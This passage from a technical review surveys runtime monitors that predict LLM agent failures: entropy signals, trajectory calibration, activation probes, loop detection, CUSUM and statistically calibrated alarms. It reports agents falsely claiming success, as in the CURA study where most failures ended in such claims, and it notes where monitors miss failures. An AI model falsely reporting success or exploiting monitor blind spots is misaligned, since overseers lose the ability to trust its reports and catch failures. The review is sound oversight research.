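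The two studies differ in ways that could explain the reversal. Bhandari and Lingthep measured the agent's entropy about its own call, while Grotov and Malykh measured a second model's entropy as it processed the agent's text. Grotov and Malykh also counted a call as successful if it ran without an error, even if it was the wrong call. A monitor's designer therefore has to use labelled examples from the monitored agent to determine whether high entropy predicts success or failure.

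### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed a way to keep more of the information in a trajectory than one average can. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), has four stages:

1. A program records the log-probabilities of the tokens at every step of the agent's run.
2. It summarizes each step, for example by the mean confidence in the top token and by how much confidence varies within the step.
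3. It turns these summaries into 48 features of the whole trajectory.
4. A logistic regression, fitted to past trajectories with known outcomes, converts the features into a probability of success.

The 48 features fall into four families. Nineteen describe dynamics, meaning how confidence changes from step to step or token to token. Fourteen describe the first and last steps. Ten describe stability within steps, and five describe structure, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step.

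For example, suppose mean confidence is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 over three steps. The changes are −0.05 and −0.20, so the average change is −0.125. The trend, which is the last change minus the first, is −0.15, so confidence is falling faster. The calibrator combines such numbers with a learned weight $w_j$ for each feature $x_j$:

$$\hat{p}(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-\sum_{j=1}^{48} w_j x_j\big)}$$

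The researchers chose a linear model because labelled trajectories are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 training examples, it had lower and more stable errors on factual questions than neural networks that processed the raw sequence of probabilities. One version of the model uses all 48 features, and the other sets most weights to zero, keeping 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

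The tests covered eight benchmarks, with 165 to 500 tasks each. The agents wrote Python code to call tools such as web search, and another language model judged their final answers. The AUROCs on three benchmarks were:

| Method | SimpleQA (factual questions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
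| Mean token confidence, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Mean token confidence, all steps | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| HTC, all features | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.617 |
| HTC, selected features | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On the other five benchmarks, HTC with selected features scored between 0.66 on StrategyQA, which requires several implicit reasoning steps, and 0.82 on competition mathematics. It scored 0.69 on GAIA, the benchmark closest to open-ended agent work, with a sample of only 165 tasks.

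HTC improved calibration far more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, mean confidence in the last step had a calibration error of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.60, while HTC had a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.64. A method can achieve very low calibration error by giving every run the average success rate, but no threshold on that score would separate failures from successes. A tripwire depends on the ranking, so the AUROC matters more here.

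HTC's AUROC of 0.84 on seven pooled benchmarks also needs careful interpretation, because it is higher than its AUROC on any one of them. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a calibrator raises its pooled AUROC just by recognizing long, hard tasks. The five structural features alone reached 0.78.

Some of the other features also depend on length. The one that ranked most often among the five most important, labelled "attention entropy", measures how evenly confidence is distributed over the tokens of a step. It is not the token entropy defined earlier. If every token has the same confidence, attention entropy equals the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is 4.6 nats for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000.

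The most important single feature usually came from the first or last step. A runtime monitor can't use the last step or the total length, because neither is known until the run ends. HTC as tested is therefore a way to judge finished trajectories. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs, which would need a separate test.

### Scoring a closed agent with a small model

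HTC needs the agent's own token probabilities, which many model providers withhold. Grotov and Malykh's method, Speculative Uncertainty, gets substitute probabilities from a small open-weight model. It borrows from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small "draft" model propose tokens that a large model accepts or rejects. Here, the draft model instead scores text the large model has written.

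The draft model, Qwen3-4B, processes the agent's reasoning and proposed command before the command runs. The monitor computes eight statistics over the latest three steps for each of three signals: surprisal, entropy and the gap between the written token and the draft model's top choice. Computing these separately for the reasoning and the command gives 48 features, and the lengths of the two add two more. A logistic regression turns these features into a probability that the command will run without an error.

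Most of the data came from Qwen3-Coder-480B working on real software issues. The researchers trained the draft model and the regression on 10,000 of its trajectories. They then tested the monitor on SWE-Bench Verified, a different set of 500 issues from GitHub:

| Signal | Needs the agent's probabilities? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | No | 0.57 |
| Draft model without extra training | No | 0.61 |
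| Mean log-probability of the whole trajectory | Yes | 0.65 |
| Mean log-probability of the latest block | Yes | 0.68 |
| Trained draft model, phases pooled | No | 0.71 |
| Trained draft model, phases separate | No | 0.77 |
| HTC on the agent's full trace | Yes | 0.82 |

Training the draft model on the agent's style of work helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77. With that training, a model less than a hundredth of the agent's size predicted errors better than the agent's own average log-probability. HTC still did best, even though it mixes reasoning with action. The study did not test phase-separated features on the agent's own probabilities, and that combination might do better still.

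The draft method also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that exposes no probabilities. The AUROC was 0.76 with a draft model trained on Claude's text and 0.69 with one trained only on Qwen's. Scoring a step took about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. All these figures come from single runs without confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

Even with an AUROC of 0.77, a monitor would miss most failures at a strict threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for single answers, it would catch about 10% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate per command. With HTC's AUROC of 0.82, it would catch about 15%.

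A command error is also different from a task failure. In the build-repair example, a perfect predictor of command errors would have flagged the first configuration command, whose error was useful, and passed the final, misleading compilation. This may partly explain why a gate built on the score reduced command errors but did not raise the rate of completed tasks.

### Matching the signal to the action

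Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, also score an agent's actions with a second model, but do not train it for the purpose. They mostly used open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The second model receives the same context and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the proposed action. The researchers then extract four different signals from its probabilities:

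- The verdict is the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the action is correct.
- Value likelihood is the log-probability of the argument values in the call, such as the amount of a refund.
- Request contrast is the same log-probability minus its value when the user's request is hidden.
- Tool choice compares the probability of the agent's chosen function with those of similar functions.

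Request contrast, the difference between an output's likelihood with and without the user's request, corrects a weakness of plain likelihood. Suppose a user asks for a refund of $25 and the agent writes $0, the default value in many forms. The second model may assign $0 a high probability, but it would do so without the request too, so the difference is small or negative. For a correct $25, the difference is large because that value is improbable without the request and very probable with it.

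The best signal depended on where the error was likely to be:

| Kind of action | Best single signal | AUROC | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that operates several apps (AppWorld) | Verdict | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| Simple function calls (xLAM) | Request contrast | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Nested function calls (NESTFUL) | Value likelihood | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Calls for which a required argument is missing | Value likelihood | 0.573 | 0.528 |
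| Calls with a high risk of choosing the wrong function | Tool choice | 0.681 | 0.624 |

The verdict did best where a reader could judge the action as a whole. It barely correlated with the accuracy of individual arguments (0.02, compared with 0.41 for value likelihood). The verdict is the second model's probability for its own one-word judgement, not a measure of surprise at the agent's text, so its success on AppWorld doesn't show that the agent's errors were surprising.

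Value likelihood was sometimes higher for mistakes than for correct calls, when the usual, fluent call was wrong and the correct one needed an unusual argument. Zhao and colleagues therefore used labelled examples to decide, for each kind of action, whether a high score meant safety or danger. After that correction, averaging the signals' rankings came within 0.02 AUROC of the best single signal across the kinds of action they compared. This makes the average a safer choice for an operator who does not know in advance where errors will occur.

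These signals have an advantage over repeated sampling when an agent's samples rarely differ. Two closed models repeated the same call in 94% to 96% of resamples, so agreement among samples reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for request contrast. On models whose samples varied more, agreement was competitive but required several extra generations.

A second model can judge only what the agent wrote and what is in the context. The researchers report that their method failed as a per-call monitor on τ²-bench, where many of the agent's failures came from steps it left out. Bhandari and Lingthep had the same problem in 311 of the 4,147 steps they evaluated, where the agent should have called a tool but did not, leaving no tool-call tokens to score.

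### Probes on internal activations

A probe may do better, because the model's activations can contain information that its output probabilities do not. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared token signals with two methods based on activations. The first, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the activations move between observation, reasoning, action and feedback. The second, the Action Representation Probe, takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run and feeds them to a simple classifier. Three small coding models worked on command-line, database and Python tasks, with up to ten turns each. The AUROCs for task success were:

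| Model and task | Calibrated log-probability | HTC | Latent dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, command line | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, database | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, command line | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, database | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
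| DeepSeek 6.7B, command line | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, database | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Average log-probability was close to chance in six of the nine settings. HTC, which uses the same probabilities, did better in every case, so averaging discarded useful information. A method based on activations was best in all nine.

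Some of the individual differences are small for the amount of data. There were only 200 command-line tasks, so an AUROC for one of those settings has a standard error of about 0.04. The database and Python results are more reliable because those tests had about 1,000 tasks each. The action probe may partly detect which kinds of task are hard, because the activations carry information about the task as well as the action. Mammen and colleagues average the probe's input over the whole trajectory, so these results do not show how early the probe could give a warning.

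Other probes check individual tool calls, which is closer to what a tripwire must do. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had each of 18 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, write 750 short function calls. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the call. At that point the call is complete but has not run, so a harness could still block it.

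Most probes reached AUROCs above 0.80. They worked best in the middle and later layers, and their AUROCs were about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds of error, such as missing arguments, often scored above 0.75 on kinds absent from their training data. This generalization is useful because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance.

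Yeats and colleagues tested only short, clearly specified calls without a long history. They also excluded models with an accuracy of 80% or less, so each probe's test set of about 225 calls contained fewer than 45 errors.

Bhandari and Lingthep found less favourable results for probes on longer agent tasks. The entropy of the tool call had a higher AUROC than their probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, including ordinary tasks without an attack. But most of the differences could have been due to chance. The only ones that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons were for one model under one attack, where the probe scored 0.43 and entropy scored 0.76.

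Their probe used less information than the probes of Yeats and colleagues. It used only final-layer activations from just before the agent wrote the call, whereas entropy was computed from the finished call. It was trained on about 340 steps per model. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of layer, timing and training data can matter as much as the choice between activations and probabilities.

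Activations may also help detect omitted tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a task needed a tool even when the agent failed to call one. Such a probe works before the agent has written anything, so it doesn't depend on the tokens of a call the agent may never make.

### Loops and falling entropy

A tripwire that fires only on high surprise misses failures where surprise is low, and looping agents are the clearest example. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments that returns the same observation. In its example, an agent searches a grid for unvisited servers but doesn't mark the server it finds as visited, so the same search returns the same server three times.

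*TIDE* (2026) found much lower entropy in looping actions than in other actions. It attributes this to overconfidence, with the agent sure of a wrong approach and repeatedly trying it. But repetition can also lower entropy by itself, as with the error line printed 500 times. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) shows this in two mathematics solutions by a small model, where the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the final loop began.

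In either case, a monitor based on mean entropy would rate the loop as one of the safest parts of the run. A program can detect exact repetition without token probabilities by comparing each call and its result with earlier ones. A token signal is therefore most useful if it gives a warning before the repetition starts.

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues report that the entropy of an agent's actions gave early warning of looping, drifting below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. Their monitor uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent values with values from runs that did not loop. The test counts how often a recent value is lower than a normal one, which should happen about half the time in a healthy run. Neighbouring turns in a run tend to resemble each other, though, so a threshold taken from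 the standard form of the test could produce too many alarms.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops within reasoning text often followed a surge of high-entropy tokens, in which the model reconsidered its approach. A classifier trained on the model's activations flagged the loop about 1,500 tokens before the text began to repeat. Entropy may therefore rise before a reasoning loop and fall once the model is in it, whereas it falls steadily before a loop of actions.

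A monitor can detect both unusually high and unusually low entropy by measuring how far entropy is from its usual value. If tool calls in healthy runs have a mean entropy of 0.10 nats and a standard deviation of 0.03, both 0.19 and 0.01 are three standard deviations from the mean. Flagging low entropy will also produce false alarms, because an agent that correctly makes the same edit in 50 files will become very predictable. Raising an alarm only when low entropy coincides with a lack of new observations would remove some of these false alarms.

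How often agents loop depends on the model and the environment, and newer models may loop less. In *TIDE*'s text-based tasks, repeated loops made up 63% of Mistral-7B's actions in one game, but almost none of DeepSeek-V3.2's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Model size helped less for agents that operate a screen. Qwen3-VL-235B spent 33% of its actions in loops on Android tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 22% on Windows tasks but only 1% on another set of desktop tasks.

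Some stuck agents never repeat themselves exactly. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (2026) measures the variety of tools an agent calls, which requires only a log of its actions. Coding agents that wandered without finishing relied on fewer tools than successful ones, and an alarm based on this caught 70% of them and went off falsely on 5% of the other runs. The main sample had only 20 runs, so a single run could change either rate by at least five percentage points. Larger sets of runs by Llama and GPT-5 agents showed a difference in the same direction, but a separate collection covering more than 15 families of tasks showed no effect.

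### How early a warning can come

Many of the results so far come from a few hundred runs or fewer for each model and task, and several of the methods use information from the end of the run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the signals change over time in a larger test. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer 646 difficult questions from three benchmarks. Each model attempted every question eight times, for about 26,000 runs in total.

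At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence was the best signal, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Token signals were weaker and less consistent. For example, the AUROC for the perplexity of the last step ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC for the highest entropy of any token in the run varied less, from 0.61 to 0.76.

Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

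Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. Agents switched at least once in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the benchmark with the longest runs, and 8.5 times on average. Confidence in an abandoned search is a poor guide to the next one. The correlation between stated confidence and the correctness of the final answer stayed below 0.15 before the last switch, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 by five steps after it.

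Token probabilities early in a run can sometimes help predict failure. *AgentStop* (2026) tests ways to end hopeless runs on personal computers. In its coding runs, the least probable tokens in the first ten steps tended to be less probable when the run failed than when it succeeded. The agent solved only 18.8% of its tasks, so some of this difference may reflect problems that were too hard for it from the start.

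The weak results at the halfway point matter most for a monitor meant to predict the final outcome. An agent that searches in the wrong place loses only time and can still find the answer, so there may be no failure to detect yet. Deleting the wrong database can be permanent, so a monitor has to catch that command before it runs, even if the task's outcome was unpredictable ten steps earlier.

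## Turning a score into an alarm

To stop an agent before a bad command runs, a monitor needs a rule that turns its scores into a decision at every step. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the alarm as the first step at which a statistic $W_t$, computed only from what has happened so far, exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\}$$

The designer has to find a statistic that rises quickly when the agent is failing and a threshold that healthy runs rarely cross.

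### Repeated testing

The simplest rule compares each step's score with a fixed threshold. If each healthy step independently has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 39% over 50 steps and 63% over 100. To keep that chance at 10% over a 100-step run, the monitor could fire on only about 0.1% of healthy steps.

False alarms are a bigger problem for monitors that check every token. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied detectors that look for the point where a text stops being faithful to its sources. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text required a rate of about 0.01% per token.

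Statisticians call this problem peeking. An ordinary test's 5% error rate holds only if the researcher looks at the data once. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

Steps in a real run are not independent. An agent that reads a strange log file may produce five high scores in a row, which count as one false alarm for the run. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, the share of 50-step runs with a false alarm can be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so the operator has to measure it.

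*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses each run's highest score to decide whether to raise an alarm. With a fixed threshold, a run raises an alarm only if its highest score exceeds that threshold, so the operator can record just that score for each run. If 100 of 1,000 successful runs exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 10% per run, regardless of how the steps within a run depend on each other.

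### CUSUM

A single-step threshold ignores all earlier steps. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule, now called CUSUM (cumulative sum), that adds up small deviations. If $x_t$ is the score at step $t$, the rule is:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The alarm fires when the sum $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is slightly above the average healthy score, so the sum tends to fall back towards zero while the agent is doing well. It climbs only if scores stay above $k$. The reset at zero stops a long healthy stretch from driving the sum far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

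Suppose a monitor rescales token entropy so that healthy steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer chooses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. From step 4 the agent is in trouble and its scores are moderately high:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $x_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

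CUSUM fires at step 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that fires on 1% of healthy steps would be 2.33, and no score in the table is close to that.

If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 340 healthy steps. When a failure raises the mean score by one standard deviation, CUSUM detects it after about 8 steps on average, compared with about 25 for a single-step threshold with the same false-alarm rate. For a jump of four standard deviations, the single-step threshold is slightly faster. CUSUM is therefore better suited to an agent that gradually goes wrong, and a single-step threshold to a sudden spike, such as one caused by a guessed release number.

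The allowance $k$ comes from a more general version of the rule. If the designer knows the distribution of scores in healthy steps, $p_0$, and in failing steps, $p_1$, the best quantity to add at each step is the log-likelihood ratio $\log\big(p_1(x_t)/p_0(x_t)\big)$. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1, this ratio is $x_t - 0.5$, so $k$ is 0.5. When the distributions are unknown, Itkin sets $k$ halfway between the mean scores of healthy and failing tokens.

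*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM to entropy to detect when a model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning. It also gives a guarantee for the threshold. With log-likelihood ratios, setting $h = \log\gamma$ ensures an average of at least $\gamma$ steps before a false alarm. Raising $h$ from 4.6 to 9.2 raises this lower bound on the average from 100 steps to 10,000, but only roughly doubles the delay before a true alarm. The bound is conservative, since at $h = 4$ it is only 55 steps, while the true average in the bell-curve example is about 340.

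No rule can detect a change instantly. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if false alarms are at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average, the worst-case average delay is at least about:

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per failing step. CUSUM with the correct distributions reaches this limit when false alarms are very rare.

Real monitors fall far short of the theoretical limit on detection delay. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained a false or unsupported statement. The detectors used 33 features per token, including log-probabilities from the model that wrote the text. With false alarms 100 tokens apart on average, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM on the output of a small neural network caught only 24% of the errors, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens for those it caught. When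 missed errors were counted as delays lasting until the end of the text, the detectors' average delays ranged from 56 to 66 tokens.

Most of the improvement over a simple linear detector came from a better score for each token, which cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating the scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Accumulation therefore can't compensate for a score that barely distinguishes failing steps from healthy ones.

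CUSUM needs time to work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a monitor that uses CUSUM with one that judges each step without using earlier steps. The CUSUM monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures when the run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, but only 9 points more when three steps or fewer remained.

### Calibrating on successful runs

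An operator needs only successful runs to measure a rule's false-alarm rate. In about 315 attempts, an agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks produces 299 successes but only 16 failures. The measured rate does not depend on what failures look like, so it stays valid when the agent fails in a new way.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit the score itself using only successful runs. Their monitor for robots applies a linear probe to the model's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains. It then compares this estimate with the share remaining at the same time in a typical successful run. If a typical successful run takes 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates 70%, the score is 0.3, and the alarm fires when the score exceeds the threshold.

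Tests or people must confirm the successes used for calibration. An operator who trusts the agent's own reports will calibrate on some failures too. Failures tend to have high scores, so including them raises the threshold and makes the monitor miss more failures later.

### Learn-then-Test

A rate measured on a few runs may be low by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that allows for this. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, and an acceptable risk, $\delta$, that the true rate will turn out to be higher. The procedure then selects a threshold $\hat b$ for which:

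$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate at } \hat b \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability concerns the draw of the calibration runs. With $\delta = 5\%$, about one operator in twenty could be unlucky and get a threshold with a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$. For a runtime alarm the procedure works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before examining the calibration runs.
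2. For each threshold, count the successful calibration runs on which the alarm would have fired.
3. Compute the probability of getting so few false alarms, or fewer, if the true rate were $\alpha$.
4. Starting from the highest threshold, accept each one as long as this probability is at most $\delta$. Stop at the first one that fails and use the last one accepted.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the problem of repeated testing. To choose a threshold whose true rate exceeds $\alpha$, the procedure must first accept the highest such threshold, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$. The Bonferroni correction, a common alternative, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a $\delta$ of 5%, each would have to pass at 0.05%.

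The number of runs needed is easiest to calculate when the alarm never fires on any of them. If the true false-alarm rate were $\alpha$, the probability of $n$ successful runs without an alarm would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. This must be at most $\delta$, which gives:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, 29 clean runs are enough to certify a false-alarm rate below 10%, since $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Sadhuka and colleagues derive the same minimum for a method that sets the threshold directly from the maxima of successful runs.

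With the minimum number of runs, the threshold must be higher than every run's score, so one unusual but healthy run can raise it a lot. A larger sample allows some false alarms. With 100 successful runs, an operator can certify a false-alarm rate below 10% if the alarm fires on no more than four of them. The limit is well below ten because a sample can have few false alarms by chance.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution as future runs. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. But ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent runs if the operator wants a guarantee for new tasks.

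### Anytime-valid alarms

A threshold calibrated on whole runs is valid for runs like those in the sample. If the operator later raises the step limit from 50 to 100, healthy runs get more chances to cross the threshold. Anytime-valid methods instead control false alarms over a run of any length, so the operator may stop or extend the run for any reason.

Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods through betting. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the run is not healthy. The bets are fair, meaning that if the run is healthy, the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. Wealth that changes in this way is called a martingale. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a gambler rarely becomes rich:

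$$P\Big(\sup_t M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha$$

Here $M_t$ is the gambler's wealth after step $t$. An alarm that fires when wealth reaches 10 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, even if the run never ends. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers this limit to 1%.

Suppose high entropy occurs in 10% of healthy steps and 40% of failing steps. A suitable bet multiplies wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after a step with high entropy, and by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 after any other step. In a healthy run the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the first and third steps have high entropy and the second does not, wealth goes from 1 to 4, then to 2.7, then to 10.7, and the alarm fires at the third step.

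The logarithm of this wealth is a sum of log-likelihood ratios, as in CUSUM, but without the reset at zero. A long normal start therefore delays any later alarm. After 20 normal steps, the gambler's wealth has fallen to 0.0003, and the gambler would need eight high steps in a row to reach 10, compared with two at the start of the run. This simple bet works best when a run goes wrong from the beginning.

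Ville's threshold can also be stricter than necessary, because wealth usually overshoots $1/\alpha$. In an example from *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test designed for a 5% error rate may have a true rate of 3.2%. Committing to a maximum number of steps allows a lower threshold, but the guarantee may not hold beyond that limit. Many agents already have a step limit, so this would often add no new restriction.

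A more serious difficulty is that fair bets require exact knowledge of how healthy runs behave. Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate the bets from data. They started with a verifier, a second model that scores the agent's progress after each step. For each step, a simple classifier used the scores so far to estimate the probability $g$ that the run would succeed. Combined with the overall success rate $\pi$, this gives the likelihood ratio:

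$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 30% chance of success, the likelihood ratio of failure to success is (0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.2), or about 9.3. Estimating this ratio requires examples of both failed and successful runs.

With estimated ratios, alarms based on Ville's threshold exceeded their false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore kept the ratio as a score but set the threshold from the maxima of successful runs. With a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results were:

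| Rule for the alarm | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability of success falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio crosses a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score crosses a threshold set from run maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio crosses a threshold set from run maxima | 31% | 78% |

Using the verifier's probability as a cutoff worked worst, since it stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. Recalibrating the probabilities did not reliably fix this, because calibration does not limit how many successful runs dip below a cutoff at some point. The scores in this study came from a separate model, but the same procedure works with token entropy or any other score.

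### What the guarantees cover

These methods limit false alarms when conditions match those of the calibration runs, but they don't guarantee any level of recall. A monitor that never fires meets any false-alarm limit, and one that fires on a random 5% of runs meets a limit of 10%. The methods don't guarantee safety either, because a single missed failure could delete a database.

The limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all runs, so the rate can be higher for some kinds of task. When the agent or its tasks change, the operator has to recalibrate, because the old threshold may no longer keep false alarms within the limit.

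### CURA, an alarm for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested a complete alarm of this kind on agents that operate a desktop computer. The main agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. It fully solved 290 and failed 71.

Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent never declared that it had failed. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they reserved that option for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. In four cases the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the earlier check. Overall, 19% of its claims of success were false. The share rose with the number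 of steps taken, from 12% for claims made within ten steps to 59% for claims made after fifty.

CURA, short for Certified Runtime Alarms, combines six signals at each step:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
- how far the next screenshot is from a prediction based on successful runs
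- the number of tokens the agent writes
- how the agent's time is spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

These signals are mostly behavioural, and none of them uses token probabilities. CURA rescales them using successful runs, adds them up and feeds the total into CUSUM with $k = 0.5$. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold at 95% confidence:

| False-alarm limit | Measured false-alarm rate | Recall | Median warning before the end |
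|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures and fired on 19 of the 290 successes, so the odds of failure were about 6 times higher among runs that set off the alarm than among all runs. Lowering the threshold never delays the alarm on a given run, but the median warning in the table gets shorter because lower thresholds also catch failures that leave less time to react.

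Kumar and colleagues measured these rates on the same successful runs they used to set the thresholds. They therefore repeated the whole procedure 200 times, each time setting aside some successful runs for testing. At the 10% limit, the false-alarm rate on those runs averaged 5.6%, and recall was 41%. The false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 4.5% of repetitions, close to the 5% that the method allows.

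CURA also caught more failures than an anytime-valid version based on betting, though that version fired earlier. The betting version's false-alarm rate was 9.7% at the 10% limit.

### Token counts and token probabilities

Failed runs tend to be long. Half of the successes took 10 steps or fewer, while the median failure took 23. Once a run had ended, the total number of tokens the agent wrote distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. A combination of eight behavioural signals reached 0.828, but the difference was not statistically significant.

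CURA had a clearer advantage while the agent was still working. Kumar and colleagues used the same calibration procedure to build alarms from the token count and from the number of steps:

| False-alarm limit | CURA's recall | Recall with token count | Recall with step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% limit, CURA and the token count differ by only six failures, so anyone proposing a more elaborate monitor should show that it outperforms the token count.

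Token log-probabilities did poorly at detecting false claims of success. Kumar and colleagues could read them in full only on a second, smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which claimed success 214 times and was wrong 118 times. The best summary of its log-probabilities separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687, lower than several behavioural signals. For the main agent, they report that log-probabilities added no predictive power beyond run length.

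The score of 0.687 is close to Grotov and Malykh's result for average log-probabilities in coding agents, but the CURA study did not test the richer features that performed better in Grotov and Malykh's study. Dubey also found no benefit from token surprisal, since removing it from a monitor that tracked the agent's text and actions did not change the AUROC. But many of the failures in Dubey's study were injected faults, such as loops and tool errors, which show up in an agent's actions anyway.

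### Fast and quiet failures

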